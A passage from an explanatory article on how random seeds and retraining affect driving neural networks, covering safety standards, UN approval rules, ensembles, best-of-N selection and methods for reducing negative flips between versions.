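| Training runs, all passed | Share of future runs that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 12 | up to 22% |
| 59 | up to 5% |

Havrylov and colleagues needed seven days for their shortened training of VAD. At that rate, 59 runs would occupy one machine for more than a year. A developer who retrains every few months could not do this for each version on one machine, but could split the runs across several.

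Even if 59 training runs all succeeded, that would not prove that the sixtieth network is safe, and an unreliable training process may still produce an excellent network. Direct tests of a frozen network are therefore better evidence of its safety than tests of other networks from the same process. Repeated training is valuable when direct tests cannot cover rare cases, or when a manufacturer wants approval for future versions without repeating every test.

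### What do standards and approval rules require?

Several researchers tried to adapt ISO 26262 to machine learning before a separate document covered machine learning. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) goes through each requirement in the standard's part on software, adapts it to networks trained on labelled examples and proposes additional requirements to fill the gaps.

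In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It covers AI in safety-related vehicle functions and isn't limited to particular AI methods. It adapts ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and extends ISO 21448, which covers risks that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough at its task. A network that brakes late because of its seed belongs in the second category, because the computer executes the network correctly but the network itself is inadequate.

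According to the introduction to ISO's August 2024 draft, applications vary too widely and the technology is changing too quickly for detailed process or product requirements to be possible. Developers instead have to construct an assurance argument for their own project, a reasoned case, supported by evidence, that the AI system is safe enough. ISO's published edition has a section on retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment, which suggests that ISO did not regard retraining as a routine software change.

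Hawkins lists many of the specification's requirements. Developers must justify their choice of AI methods, manage their datasets throughout the system's life, train on one dataset and evaluate on another, and give every test case a pass criterion. They must also provide evidence that the system has no unintended functions. None of the listed requirements covers seeds, repeated training runs or the variation between them. His example doesn't cover the whole specification, so the full text may contain such a requirement.

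The same is true of the development log in his example. The developers record the type of model, the training methods, the improvements during training and the reasons for their final choice, but not the seeds. To repeat the training, a developer would also need the exact initial weights, which in this case came from a network for an automated truck.

His example also shows where comparing several seeds would be useful. The images came from German roads and a different camera than the British car's. The developers removed irrelevant signs and judged the cameras comparable. But in experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, networks that agreed on familiar cameras differed on a new one. Images taken on British roads with the car's own camera would therefore be a good test of whether the candidates are equivalent.

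The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully automated cars on 24 June 2026. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must operate an audited safety management system, use credible test environments, demonstrate that the car poses no unreasonable risk and monitor it after sale. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. The secretary of the responsible UN working party told AFP that he expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

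The rules centre on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the car is safe enough to sell. The draft does not set a single performance score that a car must reach. In a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group says the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with fixed pass marks.

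Neither WAM's list of requirements nor Sidley's account mentions seeds or repeated training, but both are short summaries and may omit details of the regulation. A draft guidance document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs covers approval procedures, safety cases and incident reporting, but adds no new obligations. It could explain how a manufacturer should treat retraining in a safety case, but could not itself require anyone to train a network several times.

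With a safety case, the manufacturer has to argue why old test results still apply to a retrained network, and an assessor has to decide whether the argument is convincing. That decision can affect other countries, because under a 1958 UN agreement with 62 parties, automated cars produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to The Korea Herald. More than half of the parties voted on the rules, all in favor. The United States, Canada and China adopted the same rules under a separate 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals.

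Monitoring after sale can reveal some of what approval tests miss. The operator with 2,000 cars logs 50 million miles in three months. Over that distance, cars with the human injury rate would cause about 39 reported injuries. If retraining doubled that rate, the expected number would rise to 77, and the operator would almost certainly notice. If retraining doubled the death rate, the expected number of deaths would rise from about 0.5 to 1.1, too small a difference to detect before the next version replaces the network.

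## What makes training less dependent on its initial values?

A developer can make training runs agree by holding every source of randomness constant, but every run will then repeat any fault. More useful measures rule out bad solutions or limit the damage that one unlucky run can do.

### Data that separate the cues

In the two-signal braking problem, adding one scene with a closing gap and broken brake lights leaves (1, 0) as the only weights that fit, whatever the initial values were. One scene is enough because the recordings left only one direction in the space of weights undetermined. In a larger linear model, each added scene removes at most one undetermined direction, so a model with 50 undetermined directions needs at least 50 suitable scenes.

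Training also has to run long enough to reach the remaining solution. If the developer samples the added scenes more often, so that they make up a tenth of the training data instead of a thousandth, the leftover difference between the weights halves in about 71 steps instead of 6,900. But this also gives any wrong labels among those scenes more influence. Bojarski and colleagues found that even a few corrupt training examples disproportionately harmed PilotNet.

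Teney and colleagues list other kinds of data that can separate cues, including recordings from several environments and counterfactual examples. A simulator could produce a counterfactual example by replaying a scene with the brake lights off and everything else unchanged.

New labels are sometimes enough to make training less dependent on its initial values. NVIDIA's augmentation for PilotNet shifted images as if the world were flat, which distorted lamp posts and other upright objects by an amount that depended on the shift. As long as the label was the human driver's path, a network could work it out from this distortion instead of from the road.

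To measure how much networks copy the human driver's lane position, Bojarski and colleagues recorded the same motorway twice, once with the human driving near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. In simulation, a network that relies on the road should take the same position both times. Networks trained on human paths often followed the human's offset by more than 50%, where 100% means copying it completely. NVIDIA then trained networks with the lane centre, marked by human labellers, as the correct answer. Human drivers typically wander around the centre with a standard deviation of 20 cm, so the distortion no longer revealed the correct answer. These networks followed the human's offset by less than 5% and drove very well on the road.

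The distortion lowered the training error, so this fault was probably structural, and a new seed would not have removed it. Bojarski and colleagues don't report whether the new labels also made runs with different seeds more similar. Either way, the developer has to know or suspect which cues to separate.

### Shared pretrained weights

Starting every run from the same pretrained weights narrows the range of initial values, but in a 2019 experiment by Codevilla and colleagues, this hardly reduced the spread of results in dense traffic.

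Suppose pretraining left the braking network's weights at (−0.2, 0.8), and each seed changes each weight by at most 0.02. Every run then ends within 0.02 of (0, 1) in each weight. The developer would see almost no variance between seeds, yet none of the networks would brake properly for a car with broken brake lights. Starting from (0.8, −0.2) would give equally consistent networks that do brake. Agreement between pretrained networks is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone also tests them on scenes where the cues differ.

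### Building knowledge into the network

Developers can also withhold irrelevant information from a driving network so that the network cannot learn to depend on it. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (Behl, Chitta and colleagues, 2020) splits the task between two networks. A perception network turns the camera picture into a simplified picture with six classes: road, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians, green lights and red lights. A driving network receives this picture, the car's speed and a navigation command. The simplified picture leaves out shadows, clouds and buildings, so the driving network cannot use them as cues.

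Behl and colleagues tested seed variance using a version that shows vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights as plain rectangles. Labelling the 1,600 images needed to train the perception network would take an estimated 50 hours. They trained the driving network with five seeds, starting from random values. They also trained CILRS five times on the same 10 hours of driving, starting from ImageNet weights. All ten networks drove in a town and weather absent from the training data.

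| NoCrash task | CILRS, success rate ± standard deviation | Simplified pictures, success rate ± standard deviation | Coefficient of variation, CILRS | Coefficient of variation, simplified pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty town | 41.2 ± 8.7% | 81.2 ± 5.4% | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Regular traffic | 30.4 ± 6.2% | 69.6 ± 3.6% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Dense traffic | 5.6 ± 7.1% | 24.8 ± 6.3% | 1.27 | 0.25 |
| Average of the three | 25.6 ± 6.2% | 58.0 ± 2.8% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

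The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Behl and colleagues say it fell by an order of magnitude, but by their own figures it fell by a factor of about 3.5 to 6. Much of the reduction comes from better driving, because doubling the mean halves the coefficient even if the standard deviation stays the same. In dense traffic, the standard deviation fell only from 7.1 to 6.3 points.

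Comparing the spread between networks with the spread expected from chance in the test gives better evidence. Each task has 50 episodes (25 routes in two kinds of weather), so chance could give the three-task average a standard deviation of up to about 3.4 points for CILRS and 3.5 points for the design with simplified pictures. The CILRS networks had a standard deviation of 6.2 points, so they probably differed in quality. The networks with simplified pictures had one of 2.8 points, no more than repeated tests of a single network might produce. This suggests a real reduction in seed variance, but five runs per design are too few to establish it. For the difference to be statistically significant, one standard deviation would have to be about three times the other, and the ratio is 2.2.

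CILRS may also have been an unusually weak baseline. The best CILRS network released by its developers succeeded in 71% of empty-town episodes under the same test conditions, while the five retrained networks averaged 41%. Behl and colleagues suggest that different training data could explain the gap.

All five driving networks used the same perception network, so the measured spread doesn't include the effect of retraining it. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian is absent from every driving network's input. Removing too much information from the input also makes driving worse. When Behl and colleagues removed the separate class for lane markings, the success rate fell from 67% to 29%, even with perfect simplified pictures taken directly from the simulator.

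Another approach is to build known physics into the network. Piccinini, Mungiello and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Structured Neural Networks to Control the Steering Dynamics of Autonomous Race Cars*, did this for a network that converts a planned path into steering angles. It starts from the angle that simple geometry requires,

$$\delta=\frac{a_y L}{v^2}$$

where $a_y$ is the planned sideways acceleration, $L$ the distance between the axles and $v$ the speed. For a car with 3 m between its axles, cornering at 50 m/s with a sideways acceleration of 15 m/s², this gives 0.018 radians, or about 1 degree. The network learns corrections for effects such as tyre behaviour and aerodynamics, using equations from vehicle dynamics. It has only 160 weights.

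Piccinini and colleagues compared the structured network with a general network that had nearly the same number of weights. They trained both on one lap of a real race car and tested them on another lap, driven faster and on different tyres. They repeated the training from ten sets of initial values for each design. The structured network's error hardly changed, while the general network's varied widely. They show this only as a boxplot, without standard deviations. They conclude that a developer would have to train the general network several times to get a satisfactory result.

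The comparison somewhat favours the structured network, because only 90 of its 160 weights started from random values, while all of the general network's did. The randomly initialised weights were those of fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every input. The structured network was also more accurate. With the largest training set, its typical error on the test lap was 0.103 degrees, compared with 0.217 for the general network. With the smallest, its error was 0.097 degrees, compared with 0.327.

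These errors are measured against recorded steering, and neither network drove the car in this study. The method also depends on having good equations. Engineers have equations for how speed and sideways acceleration determine steering, but not for whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb.

### Choosing the best of several runs

A developer can train several networks and keep the one with the best score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The best of twenty lies 1.87 above it, so training four times as many networks increases the average gain by about 61%.

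Some of this gain is luck in the test. In the earlier example of seed and evaluation variance, the scores had a variance of 36, of which 13 came from the networks and 23 from the test. The standard deviation was therefore 6 points, so the best of five networks will score 7.0 points above the mean on average. Only 13/36 of that advantage comes from the network itself, so the same network should average 2.5 points above the mean on a new test.

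In *Sequence of Expert*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025; a different group from the MOVER researchers) trained Pluto, a planner that learns from recorded human driving, with four seeds. They tested the resulting networks in closed-loop simulation on nuPlan. Two of them tied for first place on one set of 1,118 scenarios, with 90.0 points each. On a separate set with the same mix of scenario types, they scored 90.3 and 89.3, a difference that a developer could not have predicted from the tied scores.

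A fresh test doesn't help if it has the same weakness as the one used for selection. In mid-2019, new versions of PilotNet kept scoring better in NVIDIA's simulator but became less stable on the road. The simulator shifted recorded pictures in the same way as the training program, so networks that relied on the resulting distortion scored higher. Bojarski and colleagues had changed the network's design and the choice of training data as well as the seed, but picking the best of many seeds in that simulator would have carried the same risk. To choose a network for unfamiliar conditions, Teney and colleagues suggest using test data from those conditions or an expert's knowledge of which cues matter.

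### Averaging several networks

Instead of choosing one network, a developer can run several and average their outputs. Such a group is called an ensemble. Suppose the steering errors of $M$ networks each have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average contains $M$ terms for individual networks and $M(M-1)$ terms for pairs:

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\left[M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M}$$

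For $\rho=0.5$ and $M=5$, this is $0.5\sigma^2+0.1\sigma^2=0.6\sigma^2$. Even with a thousand networks, it would not fall below $0.5\sigma^2$.

If the networks differ only in their seed, $\rho\sigma^2$ is the error variance they share, for example because they learned from the same recordings. The rest depends on the seed, and averaging five networks reduces it from $0.5\sigma^2$ to $0.1\sigma^2$. In this example, averaging cuts the variance in steering caused by the seed by 80%, but the total error variance by only 40%.

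An ensemble can therefore be consistent and still wrong. If many braking networks start from random weights centred on zero, their average approaches (0.5, 0.5). When the brake lights ahead fail, the ensemble brakes at half strength almost regardless of the seeds. That is better than not braking, but it may not prevent a collision. The car must also run every network on each camera image, so five networks need about five times as much computing as one.

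Averaging treats all the networks as equally trustworthy. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, use labelled data to decide which model to correct. Their method, designed for yes-or-no questions, finds the two models that disagree most and the cases where they disagree. It then moves the predictions of the model that fits the labels worse in those cases towards the labels and the average of all models. Repeated corrections often reduced disagreement almost to zero while keeping accuracy competitive.

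Reconciling networks that detect pedestrians would require labelled pictures of the situations in which they disagree. A developer without pictures of fog can't settle disagreements in fog this way. Haghighat and colleagues also point out that reconciling the models doesn't correct a bias they all share, because a shared bias produces no disagreement. They propose a separate correction that compares each model with labelled cases similar to the new case.

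### Averaging paths can cause a collision

Averaging the plans of several networks has the same problem as averaging the paths of drivers who passed an obstacle on different sides. If one network plans to pass a box on the left and another on the right, the average path can go through the box.

*Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes the geometry behind this. A path on one side of an obstacle cannot be gradually deformed into a path on the other without crossing the obstacle. With $N$ obstacles there are $2^N$ combinations of sides, or eight for three obstacles. The paper builds on a planner that computes the best path for each combination and chooses the one with the lowest cost.

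Averaging speeds can be just as dangerous. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) states that the valid responses to a scene differ largely in speed rather than path. Suppose a car is about to turn across oncoming traffic at a point 20 m ahead, and an oncoming car will reach that point in 4 seconds. The first car can cross after 2 seconds by driving at 10 m/s, or it can stop and wait until the other car has passed. The average of 10 and 0 m/s is 5 m/s, and at that speed both cars reach the point at the same time.

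An ensemble can avoid this by averaging scores instead of paths. Suppose two networks rate the left path 0.9 and 0.6, the right path 0.5 and 0.8, and the path through the box 0 and 0.1. The averages are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.05, so the car follows the left path exactly as proposed. Averaging scores suits planners such as *CLOVER*, which already rank a list of candidate paths.

Li and colleagues trained the same planner with several seeds and, instead of averaging the networks, let two of them take turns, switching at every planning step. Only one network runs at a time, so the computing load stays the same, though both have to fit in memory. The idea is that when one network starts to make a mistake, the other may bring the car back on course. In one example, a planner called planTF drove into a parked vehicle. When it alternated with a network trained from another seed, the second network planned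 a stop, the first soon did too, and the car stopped in time.

Li and colleagues counted the scenarios with collisions in a set of 1,118:

| When each network drove alone | planTF, scenarios | planTF, still a collision when alternating | Pluto, scenarios | Pluto, still a collision when alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both collided | 38 | 36 | 23 | 23 |
| Only one collided | 81 | 26 | 39 | 9 |
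| Neither collided | 999 | 3 | 1,056 | 4 |

For Pluto, one network had collisions in 42 scenarios and the other in 43, but alternating between them reduced the number to 36. Almost all the improvement came from scenarios where only one network had failed. The collisions they had in common remained, much as the shared error does in the ensemble formula. Alternating also caused a few collisions that neither network had alone.

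The gain depended largely on differences between the networks. Pairs of Pluto networks trained from different seeds scored 0.85 points more on average than the single networks. When Li and colleagues paired versions saved at different times in one training run, the gain was only 0.20 points.

But alternating only slightly reduced how much the result depended on which networks training had produced. The four single Pluto networks scored between 89.3 and 90.3. Li and colleagues also let three networks take turns, and the four possible trios averaged between 90.4 and 91.2, almost as wide a range. The trio without the best single network did worst. The method raised the scores, but it is less useful to a developer who wants predictable results from one release to the next.

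### Keeping a new version close to the old one

A developer who retrains a network may care more about how much the new version differs from the one already on the road than about how much all possible training runs differ from each other. Research on negative flips, the cases that only the new version gets wrong, addresses this concern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate, a common measure, as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. If the old pedestrian classifier got 9,900 pictures right and the new one gets 30 of these wrong, the rate is about 0.3%.

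The main methods, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), are ensembles and distillation, which trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs. Some researchers set an upper limit on the negative flip rate during training, while others keep the old network running and choose between its answer and the new one for each case. In its simplest form, distillation adds a penalty to the loss:

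$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta)=L(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x_i,\theta)-f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\right]^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps the new commands closer to the old ones on the $N$ scenes used for the comparison.

The penalty for differing from the old network's commands does not prevent negative flips on scenes left out of training. Suppose the old braking network has weights (1, 0), and the developer trains a new one from (−0.2, 0.8) on the original recordings. The old network's commands match the human's on every recorded scene, so the penalty is minimised by the same weights as the original loss. The new network still ends at (0, 1) and, unlike the old one, does not brake when the lights ahead fail. To prevent this negative flip, the developer has to include scenes in which the two signals differ. The old network supplies the commands for these scenes, so they need no human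 labels, but the new network also learns the old one's mistakes.

Starting the new training run from the old weights would also work here. The weights (1, 0) already fit the recordings, so the slopes are zero and training leaves the weights unchanged. If the old weights were (0, 1), training would also leave them unchanged, and the fault would persist. New recordings in which the cues differ would correct it, given enough training.

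Another option is to mix the weights of the two versions. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Schumann and colleagues that proposes this to reduce negative flips while keeping the gains of the update. In the braking example, the network halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) brakes at half strength when the lights fail, so mixing weakens the new fault without removing it. For deep networks trained from separate random values, the weights in between may work badly because a loss barrier often separates the two solutions. Mixing is more promising when the new run starts from the old weights and stays in the same valley.

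Some updates add new categories, for example when a detector that already recognises cyclists must learn to recognise people on electric scooters. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely in this case. If a cyclist's "cyclist" score was well above every other category's score before the update, it may now be only slightly above the "scooter rider" score, or below it. The paper's method preserves the margins of the old categories during training and uses distillation to keep this from harming the new ones.

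These methods come from image classification, language models and related tasks. Forcing a new planner to copy every path the old one chose could prevent useful changes, so a driving team would have to penalise changes from acceptable to unacceptable plans more than others.

NVIDIA used a simpler check for PilotNet. It added new recordings in small portions, trained a preliminary network each time and compared its test results with the previous version's. If performance fell, NVIDIA examined the new recordings for errors. An unlucky seed could also cause a drop in a single training run, so developers who repeat the run with a few other seeds are less likely to blame good data.
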